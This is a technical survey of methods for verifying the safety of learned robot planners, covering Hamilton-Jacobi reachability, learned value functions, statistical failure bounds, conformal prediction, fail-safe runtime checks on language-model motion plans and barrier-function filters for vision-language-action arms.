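These systems are much smaller than those that programs can analyse with a known model, such as the quadrotor with 12 state variables. The amount of data required is the obstacle only for nonlinear systems. A linear system with 12 state variables and four inputs needs at least 16 suitable recordings, while for a nonlinear system of the same size, a grid with just two points for each state variable and input would need 65,536.

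These algorithms take a set of possible control inputs $U_t$ for each step, which the learned planner has to supply because none of them analyses a neural network. An engineer could bound the network's output over each reachable set and use those bounds as $U_t$, but this ignores how the control input depends on the state, and the error can grow as it did for the line-following robot. A runtime check avoids this problem because $U_t$ contains only the command that the planner has already chosen.

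## Learned safety functions and guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The reachable sets in the previous sections show where a robot could go under a given planner or series of commands. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability determines, for every state, whether the robot can still avoid a crash if it responds optimally to the worst possible disturbance. The result is a function of the state that the robot can evaluate while it runs.

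### The value function

Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with zero or negative values in the unsafe set. The value function is the smallest margin between now and time $T$, under the best control and the worst disturbance:

$$V(x,t) = \max_{u}\ \min_{w}\ \min_{s \in [t,T]} \ell(x(s)).$$

If $V$ is positive, the robot can stay out of the unsafe set under any disturbance. The states where $V$ is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, and from these states the disturbance can force a crash.

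Suppose a robot drives toward a wall at speed $v$ from a distance $d$, and its brakes slow it at 0.4 to 0.5 m/s², depending on the floor. If $T$ is long enough for the robot to stop, $V = d - v^2/0.8$, which is the braking robot's barrier function for the weakest brakes. At 0.5 m/s and 0.30 m from the wall, $V$ is −0.0125 m. The robot would stop in 0.25 m on the best floor, but on the worst floor it needs 0.3125 m and hits the wall. From 0.35 m away at the same speed, it can stop on any of these floors.

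For most robots nobody can write $V$ down directly, but it solves a differential equation:

$$\min\left\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H,\ \ \ell(x) - V \right\} = 0, \qquad H = \max_u \min_w\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w), \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x).$$

Here $f$ is the rate at which the state changes, so $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the value changes because the robot moves. If the robot has yet to reach its closest approach, the value stays constant under the best control and worst disturbance, and the first term is zero. If the robot is at its closest approach now, $V$ equals the present margin and the second term is zero.

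The braking example satisfies the equation. $V$ has slope 1 in $d$ and slope $-v/0.4$ in $v$. Under full braking on the worst floor, $d$ changes at a rate of $-v$ and $v$ changes at a rate of $-0.4$, so $V$ changes at a rate of $-v + v = 0$.

The control that attains the maximum in $H$ is the best evasive action. A safety filter can follow the learned planner while $V$ is clearly positive and switch to this action when $V$ approaches zero.

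### The cost of a grid

The classical solver stores $V$ at the points of a grid and works backward from time $T$. With 100 points per axis, the grid has a million points for three state variables and $10^{24}$ for twelve. At four bytes per point, the larger grid would fill four trillion one-terabyte disks. In practice, grids work for up to five or six state variables.

A grid solution also contains numerical errors, especially where $V$ has kinks. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that it is hard to predict how fine a grid must be. Grid results are usually accurate, but they lack the guaranteed error limits of a zonotope or Taylor model.

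### Worst-case camera errors

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can also verify a fixed planner that acts on a wrong estimate of the robot's state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents RoVer-CoRe, a program that combines the planner, the sensors and the robot into one system. Because the planner is fixed, the only free inputs are the disturbance and the estimation error, and the program uses the worst case for both.

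In their first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns these estimates into a turning rate. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and chose error limits that covered a given share of them. The aircraft stayed on the runway for limits that covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors. When the limits covered 99.7%, the worst case took it off the runway, but the program found other settings of the steering formula that were still safe. Each analysis took at most 2 s on a grid of about a million points.

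The other 0.32% of errors fall outside the guarantee. At ten images a second, a 20 s run has 200 images, and on average 0.64 of them would have a larger error than the analysis allows. One such error would rarely cause an accident, because the analysis assumes the worst permitted error at every moment. But the proof doesn't cover a run that contains one, and real runway images could produce larger errors than simulated ones.

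In the second test, a rover drives at 1 m/s around obstacles in the dark, a task based on a NASA concept for a lunar mission. With its headlights off, the limit on its position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction. Switching the lights on resets the error but uses a lot of energy. A neural network steers the rover, so the worst-case steering command has no simple formula. Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output at 100 million combinations of position, heading and time, which took about 30 minutes. Solving the equation took another 20 s. They then calculated how long the rover can safely drive from each state before it must turn on its lights.

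Random testing was much less reliable. For a conventional planner on the same task, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid state with random estimation errors, but missed many of the unsafe states. The results had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would have helped little. A collision may require errors that push the rover in the same direction step after step, but random errors mostly cancel out.

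In a simpler task with one obstacle, NNV 2.0, which moves sets of states from step to step, produced an unsafe set 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for a period of 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 s. RoVer-CoRe does not enclose the set in a new shape at each step, so it avoids the wrapping effect. This advantage is limited to robots with few state variables, and the rover has only three.

### A network in place of the grid

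*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns the value. Training needs no solved examples. The program draws about 65,000 random states, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at each one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training starts at time $T$, where $V$ equals $\ell$, and gradually extends to earlier times.

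The network uses sine functions instead of ReLU units because the equation contains the slopes of $V$, and the slopes of ReLU units change only in jumps. In Bansal and Tomlin's tests, networks with ReLU and other common units had errors about ten times as large.

Training took 16 hours for a problem with three state variables and 25 hours for one with ten, while a grid would have grown from $10^6$ to $10^20$ cells. In a nine-variable example, one vehicle chases two others and from some positions can force them to collide with each other. Analysing each pair of vehicles separately, instead of the full system, misses these positions.

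Later methods handle much larger problems. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report results for up to 80 state variables. They also trained a safety filter for a small racing car. The filter takes more than 16,000 sensor values as input and avoided collisions on a physical car.

### Errors on the unsafe side

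Training checks the equation only at sampled states and never reduces the error to zero, so the learned function is no longer a proof of safety. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledged this in 2020. An error that makes $V$ too low only reduces performance, because the robot avoids some safe states, but one that makes $V$ too high can cause an unsafe state to be labeled safe.

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared learned functions with a grid solution for two aircraft. DeepReach and a newer variant gave values that were too high in 34% to 56% of states. Most of these errors were harmless because they occurred far from the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In the version with six state variables, DeepReach labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe.

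Ordinary training may favour such errors. Jang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that, without disturbances, a function that satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kinks can overestimate the true value but never underestimate it. Real networks do not fit the equation this well, which may be why Givens and colleagues found errors in both directions.

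Both groups therefore train for an inequality instead of the equation. Suppose a function $W$ satisfies

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial t} + H \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad W \le \ell$$

everywhere, with $W$ in place of $V$ in $H$. Under the best control, $W$ never decreases along the robot's path. Since the margin is always at least $W$, it never falls below the starting value of $W$. The true value is therefore at least $W$, and every state where $W$ is positive is safe.

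ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, subtracts a positive amount from $\ell$ to compute $W$, so the second condition always holds. Training pushes the network to satisfy the first condition with a margin. Another term in the training objective keeps the network from labelling every state as unsafe, since a function that did so would satisfy the inequality but be useless. The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision when each learned function served as a safety filter.

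| System | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The DeepReach filter prevented hardly any of the quadrotor's collisions, and ConDR prevented only about two fifths. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because nobody had verified that these starting states were safe.

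Jang and Xiao's network also takes the positions of nearby obstacles as input, so it needs no retraining when the obstacles move. For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, 0.004% to 0.16% of runs that started from states it labelled safe ended in a collision, compared with 0.1% to 13.2% for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. In the most crowded scenes, however, Jang and Xiao's network labelled only 79% of the known safe states as safe.

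Neither method restores the proof, because training still only encourages the first condition to hold and does not guarantee it. Givens and colleagues still found violations at 1% to 3% of sampled points, and Jang and Xiao do not claim formal soundness.

### Proving a learned value function

A verifier can restore the proof if it bounds the error in the equation everywhere. Solanki and colleagues use an SMT solver to search for any state and time where the error exceeds a limit $\epsilon_2$. If the solver finds one, they train the network further near that point and search again. If the solver proves that none exists, the true value differs from the learned one by at most

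$$\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2\,(T - t),$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the largest error at time $T$. Subtracting this amount from the learned value gives a function that never labels an unsafe state as safe. The case study has only two state variables, position and speed, so the proof covers a system that a grid could also handle.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a similar loop that uses mixed-integer programming for the final check. It also models the dynamics with a neural network, so the certificate applies to the real robot only if that network is accurate.

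If the disturbance is random instead of worst-case, the value can be the probability of reaching a given set. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) constructs lower and upper bounds on this probability. As in the formula of Solanki and colleagues, the gap depends on the largest error in the equation times the remaining time. The certified bounds also require a suitable approximation at time $T$. The higher-dimensional experiments use a different approximation, so their results are only estimates. For linear motion, probabilistic zonotopes give sets that contain the state with a chosen probability.

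### Counting failure-free runs

Where no proof is possible, an engineer can run the robot many times and use statistics to limit its failure rate. The scenario bound requires independent runs under the same conditions as normal use. If the true failure rate is above $e$, the chance that $N$ runs all succeed is less than $(1-e)^N$. If all $N$ runs succeed, the engineer can therefore say with confidence $1-b$ that the failure rate is at most $e$, provided that

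$$(1-e)^N \le b.$$

For $e = 0.01$ and $b = 0.001$, this takes 688 runs, or less than six hours on one robot at 30 s per run. For $e = 10^{-6}$ and the same $b$, it takes about 6.9 million runs, or more than six years. Simulation is faster, but then the claim holds only for the simulated robot.

As with conformal prediction, the planner can be of any size. The formula also covers $k$ failures:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} e^i (1-e)^{N-i} \le b.$$

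With one failure, the claim of at most 1% needs 920 runs instead of 688.

The engineer must choose the number of runs in advance and count every attempt. A planner that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has about one chance in a thousand of passing a 688-run test. If a team tests 100 such planners and reports only the ones that pass, it has almost a 10% chance of approving at least one.

### Sampling a learned reachable tube

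In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) apply this formula to value functions from DeepReach. They choose a threshold and treat every state with a higher learned value as safe. They then draw random states from this set, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the collisions.

The main example has three cars and nine state variables. A method that allows no collisions certified 56% of the state space as 99.999% safe. Allowing some collisions raised the certified share to 81% and lowered the safety level to 99.974%. The larger set is more useful, but its permitted share of unsafe states is 26 times as high.

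Retraining the network on the simulated outcomes to correct its worst errors increased the certified share of the state space. At a required safety level of 99.99%, the share rose from 78.2% to 80% for the cars and from 33.4% to 36.6% for a rocket landing. For a landing with no-go zones, the original network gave no certified set, and the retrained one gave a set covering 19% of the state space.

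Lin and Bansal set $b$ to $10^{-16}$, so even if they had tried a million thresholds, the chance of a false claim would be at most $10^{-10}$. The choice of states matters more, because "99.99% safe" means that 0.01% of the states in the set may be unsafe, and the robot doesn't visit all states equally often. If its normal route passes through the unsafe part, it will crash far more often than once in 10,000 runs. The simulations also include no disturbances.

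### Conformal prediction

The scenario bound puts an upper limit on how often a robot fails, whereas conformal prediction gives a numerical limit that holds with a chosen probability. For example, the earlier 95% bound on stopping distance was the 95th shortest of 99 recorded stops. The same rule works for any score the engineer can record in calibration runs, such as the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.

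The rule works because the next score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the 99 old ones. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it falls in one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5%. This argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the predictor. A poor predictor makes larger errors, which raise the limit, but the probability of exceeding it is still 5%.

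The limit covers a whole run when the score is the largest error at any time in that run, but only one moment at a time when the engineer scores each moment separately.

The 95% is also an average over all possible sets of calibration runs. Lin and Bansal show that conformal prediction leads to the same formula as the scenario bound. An engineer can use this formula to calculate how reliable one particular set is. With 99 runs, the engineer can be 90% confident only that the true coverage is at least 92%.

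### When the calibration runs no longer apply

The argument about the 100 places requires exchangeability, which means every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. Scores from independent runs under unchanged conditions are exchangeable, but scores from successive moments of one run are not, because an error at one moment usually continues into the next.

A change in the surroundings breaks exchangeability. If someone polishes the floor after calibration, the new stopping distances will tend to be longer than most of those in the calibration data. Feedback from the robot's own behaviour also breaks it. If a robot uses its limit on pedestrian prediction errors to keep a larger distance from people, they may walk differently around it, which changes the errors. Recalibrating gives a new limit, but the robot then changes its behaviour again, so the new limit may also be out of date.

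Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Weighting the recordings.** If 10% of the calibration runs were on wet floors but 50% of future runs will be, each wet run can count five times and each dry run about 0.56 times. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are difficult to calculate when the data have many dimensions, which has limited the practical use of these methods.
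- **Adapting after errors.** The robot can raise its limit after each miss and lower it slowly otherwise. This controls the long-run share of misses, but the robot reacts only after a miss, which may already have caused a collision.
- **Allowing for a limited change.** *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses larger limits that stay valid if the new conditions differ from the old by no more than a given amount. If the change can alter the probability of any event by at most 2 percentage points, calibrating for 97% preserves 95% coverage. With 99 runs, the limit becomes the 97th smallest score. *When Environments Shift* (2026) combines a robust limit of this type with generative models.
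- **Recalibrating as the planner changes.** *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with feedback by combining repeated planner updates with conformal limits that tolerate adversarial changes in the data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses repeated updates for controllers based on barrier and Lyapunov functions.

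Each repair weakens the assumption that nothing changes. For example, an engineer who allows for a change of 2 percentage points still has to justify that number.

### Sampling during a drone race

A statistical check of the whole state space can exclude many safe states because of a few bad ones. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, combine a rough check of the whole space with a more detailed one near the robot. They tested this method on a simulated race between two drones with 12 state variables in total. One drone has to overtake the other and fly through a gate first.

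The global check simulates 158 pairs of nearby starting states with the same commands and records how far apart the two runs drift. It then reduces the learned value to allow for this drift. If the drone is outside the resulting certified set, a local check draws 158 random states from a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates the learned controller from each. If a run fails, the local check shrinks the ball to exclude that starting state and tries again with new samples. The learned controller flies the drone while it is inside either certified region, and a conventional planner steers it back from anywhere else.

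The method succeeded more often than the alternatives across 500 starting states, but its guarantee is weak. Smith and colleagues chose $e = 0.1$ and $b = 0.001$, so up to 10% of the states in a certified region may be unsafe. They explain that this 10% limit applies to the randomly sampled states, not to the states the drone reaches in a race.

The global figure of 10% is also too optimistic. The 158 samples give a separate drift limit for each time step, and the drift has up to a 10% chance of exceeding each limit. The proof assumes that all the limits hold together with 90% probability. But large drifts at different steps can occur in different runs, so the combined chance of error can be higher than 10%. For a flight of 30 steps, a standard correction raises the bound on that chance from 10% to about 30%.

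The program was also too slow for the drone, which needs a command every 0.1 s. A full cycle averaged 0.126 s on a fast desktop computer with a graphics processor.

### How risk adds up

A small risk per run becomes a large one over many runs. If each run has a 1% chance of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep the risk over 100 runs below 1%, the risk per run must be about 0.01%. Showing this with the scenario bound at 99.9% confidence takes about 69,000 runs without a failure. Even with a risk of one in a million per run, a robot that makes 100 runs a day for ten years has a 31% chance of failing at least once.

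If failures share a cause, such as a floor that stays wet all day, they tend to happen together. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than the formula gives, but the expected number of failures stays the same.

The figures also depend on what counts as one run. A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 200 in 20 s. If each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in those 20 s is about 18%.

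## Experiments with reachability checks on motion plans while the robot runs

A runtime check works on a finished motion plan, so the size of the planner that produced it doesn't matter. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, tried to bound the motion produced by a planner network with three layers of 256 neurons. The sets they computed grew without limit, although the simulated runs stayed bounded. Hafez and colleagues checked a three-step plan from GPT-4o, a far larger network, in 0.04 s on a laptop processor.

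The robot also needs a rule for what to do when a plan fails the check, and the rule must still work if every later plan fails too.

### Fail-safe planning

Under fail-safe planning, the robot accepts a new plan only if the plan's reachable sets avoid every obstacle and the plan ends with the robot stopped in a place where it can stay. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan it accepted.

By induction, this rule keeps the robot safe for unlimited time, although each check covers only a few seconds. At the start the robot stands still in a safe place, so staying there is a safe plan. Suppose the robot has a safe plan at some later moment. If the check accepts a new plan, that plan is safe. If the check rejects the new plan or runs out of time, the rest of the old plan is still safe, because the earlier check covered all of it, including the stop. Either way, the robot has a safe plan for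 the next moment. The argument holds for any planner, even one that is random, badly trained or hostile.

Suppose the braking robot drives at 0.5 m/s toward an obstacle 0.80 m away and gets a new plan every 0.4 s. Each plan is to drive on for 0.4 s, covering 0.20 m, and then brake to a stop over another 0.25 m. For simplicity, the robot's position is known exactly and its brakes respond at once.

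| Plan | Starts at | Would stop at | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.45 m | accepted |
| 2 | 0.20 m | 0.65 m | accepted |
| 3 | 0.40 m | 0.85 m | rejected |

After the third check, the robot carries out the braking part of plan 2 and stops at 0.65 m. It could have gone up to 0.15 m further, but only if the planner had proposed a slower third plan. The check on each plan must finish before the robot reaches the point where the previous plan starts to brake, or the robot brakes. A slow check therefore makes the robot stop more often but doesn't make it unsafe.

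### Simplex, shielding and earlier motion planners

Engineers backed up untrusted controllers with trusted ones long before robots used learned planners. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, proven controller before the machine leaves the set of states from which the simple one can recover. In fail-safe planning, the stored stop serves as the simple controller. The program only has to show that the robot can recover from the states along one plan, so it doesn't need the full set of recoverable states.

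In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shielding for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Their program takes a temporal-logic requirement and a finite model of the surroundings, and computes in advance every state from which the robot can keep meeting the requirement, whatever the surroundings do. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of this set, so the learner always has an allowed action. The method suits a robot that moves between rooms on a grid better than an arm with continuous joint angles, because the program needs a finite set of states to search.

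Reachability-based trajectory design, which Shreyas Kousik, Sean Vaskov and colleagues described in 2020, handles continuous motion. Before deployment, a program computes reachable sets for a family of manoeuvres defined by a few numbers, such as a speed and a turning rate. The sets account for the robot's errors in following each manoeuvre. During operation, the planner rules out the values whose sets touch an obstacle and picks the best of the rest. Every manoeuvre ends in a stop, so if the planner doesn't find a new one in time, the robot completes the previous manoeuvre and stops.

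Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger and colleagues applied fail-safe planning to road vehicles in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). Their program computes everywhere that other road users could go without breaking traffic rules. The vehicle carries out a planned movement only if the movement avoids all these places and a fail-safe manoeuvre is available at the end. This guarantees that the vehicle does not cause a collision, although a driver who ignores a red light could still hit it.

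### Motion commands from a language model

Hafez and colleagues applied the same rule to a language model that controls a robot directly. In each cycle, GPT-4o receives the robot's position and heading, distance readings from a laser scanner, and the distance to the goal. It returns a plan of three to five steps, each specifying a forward speed and a turning rate. The program then computes the reachable set for every step from recorded motion data and checks whether any set overlaps an obstacle.

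The overlap test is a linear program that finds the smallest factor $v$ by which the reachable set and the obstacle must both be scaled about their centres to touch. They overlap exactly when $v \le 1$. Suppose the robot's position after one second lies within 0.1 m of 1.15 m, and an obstacle covers everything within 0.1 m of 1.30 m. The centres are 0.15 m apart and the two half-widths add up to 0.20 m, so $v = 0.75$ and the plan fails the test.

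The same calculation shows how to repair the plan. Moving the reachable set back by 1 cm raises $v$ by 0.05, so a shift of slightly more than 5 cm is enough. A robot that drives for one second can achieve this by lowering its speed by slightly more than 0.05 m/s. For a plan with several steps and two commands per step, the program calculates the gradient of $v$ with respect to each command and uses it to adjust the commands within the robot's limits. It then checks the repaired plan from the beginning, so a bad repair wastes time but does not make the robot unsafe. If the repair does not succeed within one time step, the robot falls back on the previous safe plan, including its stop.

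The theorem states that the robot never collides, under these assumptions:

- Obstacles do not move during a run.
- The robot senses all obstacles instantly and knows their shapes.
- It can brake to a complete stop within a fixed number of steps and then stay there.
- Disturbances stay within a known limit, and the recorded data support valid reachable sets.

The last assumption is doubtful because the program uses the data-driven algorithm whose published margin for gaps between recordings is too small. The scanner in the experiments is also too coarse to support the sensing assumption. Its readings are 5° apart, which leaves 17 cm gaps at a distance of 2 m, and a chair leg could fit in one of these gaps.

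The experiments tested a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in two simulated environments. They also tested a physical JetRacer car in a laboratory, where ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position. For the TurtleBot3, the time for one check depended on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan.

| Steps in the plan | 3 obstacles | 5 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
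| 5 | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| 10 | 0.16 s | 0.22 s |

No collision occurred in any of these cases, and the car reached its goal despite the boxes in its way. Hafez and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so the results do not give a statistical bound on the failure rate. They also tried a filter that looks only one step ahead. It needed a distance of 0.5 m from obstacles, compared with 0.1 m for the reachability check, and still allowed some collisions.

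The language model was much slower than the check. OpenAI's usage limits allowed at most about 1.5 answers a second, and a robot at 0.5 m/s travels 0.33 m between answers. Hafez and colleagues limited the first step of each plan to 0.1 m/s, which reduces the distance to 0.07 m. But the theorem assumes that every plan is checked, while the published algorithm skips the check when the nearest obstacle is beyond a threshold distance. A robot driving at 0.5 m/s with an obstacle just beyond the threshold could travel 0.33 m before the next check and then need another 0.25 m to brake, so the threshold would have to be at least 0.58 m, plus a margin for errors.

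The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot makes progress. The prompt had to specify speeds of at least 0.1 m/s because GPT-4o otherwise tended to output zero, and some prompt wordings caused it to fail at planning altogether.

### Certified tracking of generated plans

Diffusion models and similar generators produce much longer plans, often 100 steps or more, and the robot may be physically unable to follow them exactly. Nath and colleagues add a small neural network that steers the robot along the plan. Its input is the difference between the robot's state and the next few points of the plan. In most tests, the network had only two layers of eight neurons. Once the plan is fixed, the generator is no longer part of the closed loop, so a verifier from the CROWN family can bound the robot's motion under the small network's control over all 100 steps in one calculation.

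This calculation took 52 to 123 s for a wheeled robot and a simplified quadrotor, and 2,153 s for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. That is too slow to run during operation, so Nath and colleagues build a library of plans beforehand. They draw plans from the generator, compute the robot's reachable set when following each one, and keep the plans whose sets avoid the obstacles and end at the goal. During operation, the generator still proposes a plan, but the robot follows the most similar plan in the library.

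| Generator | Plans drawn | Safe when the robot repeats the planned commands | Safe with the tracking network, without certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow-matching model | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| Vision-language model | 50 | not reported | 16% |

With the certified library, every run from the chosen starting set is proven safe if the dynamics model and the disturbance limit are correct. Most of the safety gain for the vision-language model comes from discarding its bad plans, since steering alone left 84% of runs unsafe. Nath and colleagues also tested this model's plans on a physical wheeled robot, which stayed within its computed sets in two examples.

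The reachability check revealed a danger that random testing would probably have missed. In one scenario, a million simulated runs contained only seven collisions, so a test of 10,000 runs would have had a 93% chance of containing none. The reachable set overlapped the obstacle, which showed immediately that the plan could not be certified.

A larger library is more likely to contain a plan close to the one the generator proposes. If 5% of the generator's plans are close enough to the proposed one and can all be certified, 60 random draws give a 95% chance that the library contains a close match when there are no disturbances. Processing the 60 plans one at a time would take about two hours for the simplified quadrotor and 36 hours for the one with 12 state variables.

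If the obstacles change, the program can test the stored sets against the new layout in 0.12 s without recomputing them. The published algorithm always picks the nearest stored plan, so an engineer would have to add a stop for layouts where no stored plan is safe.

### The gap between task success and safety

Vision-language-action models usually control arms that work close to other objects, but most benchmarks measure only whether the arm finishes its task. Jialiang Fan and colleagues published SafeVLA-Bench in 2026 to measure the gap between success and safety in these models. An earlier benchmark, SafeLIBERO, places an object that the robot should not disturb near the target or in the arm's path, and its results show that the gap can be wide.

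Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran the model π0.5 on 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes. It completed 60% of the tasks, but only 15% without a collision. The benchmark counts a collision when the object moves by more than 1 mm, but in the median episode the robot pushed it 148 mm.

### Barrier functions as filters

Most attempts to close this gap without retraining use a barrier function $h$ as a safety filter. The filter receives the policy's command $u_{\text{policy}}$ and solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

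$$\min_u\ \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The solution is the command closest to the policy's own that keeps $h$ from falling too fast. Suppose $h$ is the distance between a gripper and a glass, currently 0.05 m, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The gripper may then approach the glass at no more than 0.1 m/s. If the policy commands 0.2 m/s toward the glass and 0.1 m/s sideways, the filter halves the approach speed and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

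This takes much less computation than finding a reachable set. Agarwal's filter needs about 2 ms per step on a laptop's CPU, while one call to the policy takes 177 ms on the same laptop's GPU. The filter can also react between policy calls, since it corrects each action just before the robot carries it out.

Three filters from 2026 differ mainly in which parts of the arm they protect and how they locate obstacles:

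- **Agarwal's filter** encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, and the filter then follows that object in the camera image.
- **KNOWS**, from Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, protects only the gripper. It treats every object as an obstacle except the one the policy is reaching for, which it identifies from one of the policy's own attention heads.
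- **VLPSA**, from Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protects points across the whole arm and on any object the arm is holding. It builds $h$ from a three-dimensional map of occupied space by solving Poisson's equation, which gives a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in free space.

All three studies tested π0.5 on SafeLIBERO or a version of it with moving obstacles. The table gives each rate without and with the filter. The rates for Park and colleagues are averages over the benchmark's four task groups.

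| Test | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, still obstacles | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% | 15.1% → 51.7% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, still obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

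The studies count collisions differently, so comparisons between rows are only rough. Within each study, collisions fell sharply, and average task success rose or hardly changed. Avoiding collisions can raise success because a collision may ruin a task, for example by knocking the target out of reach.

Ablation tests, which remove one part of a system at a time, show which parts help prevent collisions. When Agarwal guarded only the gripper, and not the wrist and forearm, collisions with still obstacles rose from 25% to 31%. For obstacles that moved 300 mm, collisions rose from 22% to 30% when the filter kept using their original positions. In the tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, leaving the held object unprotected raised the collision rate from 9% to 23%.

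### Why filtered robots still collide

Agarwal lists the conditions under which a barrier function would, in theory, rule out collisions. They include a stationary obstacle, exact knowledge of the robot's state and all shapes, and continuous correction of the motion. The actual filter estimates the obstacle's shape from camera images and corrects commands 20 times a second. It also approximates how the arm's joints carry out each command. Agarwal therefore treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee. Park and colleagues do the same, partly because their barrier function merges two conditions into a single weaker one. Meeting both original conditions would prove separation.

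Wilkinson and colleagues claim a guarantee, provided the map of occupied space covers every obstacle. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras never captured, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and faults in how the simulator handles contact.

Evidence from physical robots is still limited. On a small SO-101 arm, the filter reduced episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. Wilkinson and colleagues ran their filter on a Franka arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. Their filter ran 150 times a second and received a new map-based barrier function 40 times a second. The barrier function stayed positive throughout a trial in which the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks. This shows that the system can keep up with moving obstacles, but not how often it would fail.

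### Over-cautious filters

The filter can leave the average success rate unchanged while changing which tasks succeed. Some tasks succeed because it prevents a damaging collision, while others fail because it keeps the arm away from where it needs to go. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

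The trade-off between task success and collision avoidance depends on the task. On SafeLIBERO tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA reduced the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0% but raised the share completed without a collision from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some failures occurred because the policy tried to pick up the wrong object and the filter correctly kept the arm away from it. With KNOWS, if the attention signal does not clearly identify a target, the filter treats everything as an obstacle, including the object the robot is supposed to grasp.

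Finer geometry reduces unnecessary caution but takes longer to compute. For VLPSA, a map with 1 cm cells over a workspace 2.4 m wide took 262 ms per update. Wilkinson and colleagues instead combined 3 cm cells for the full workspace with 1 cm cells near the task, which took 8.5 ms. Like a coarse map, a loose over-approximation in fail-safe planning causes unnecessary caution, because the check rejects plans the robot could have carried out safely.

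### When no safe action is left

A barrier filter can choose a safe command only if one exists. Suppose a person's hand moves toward the arm at 1 m/s, and the arm can retreat at 0.5 m/s at most. The distance then shrinks by at least 0.5 m every second. With $\alpha$ equal to 2 per second, the barrier condition can be met only while the hand is at least 0.25 m away, and the optimisation problem has no solution when the hand is closer.

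Each filter handles this case differently. Agarwal's program carries out the policy's original command, so it gives no protection when the danger is greatest. KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Fail-safe planning always has a stop ready, but under the theorem of Hafez and colleagues, stopping is safe only among stationary obstacles, since a moving obstacle can hit a stopped robot.

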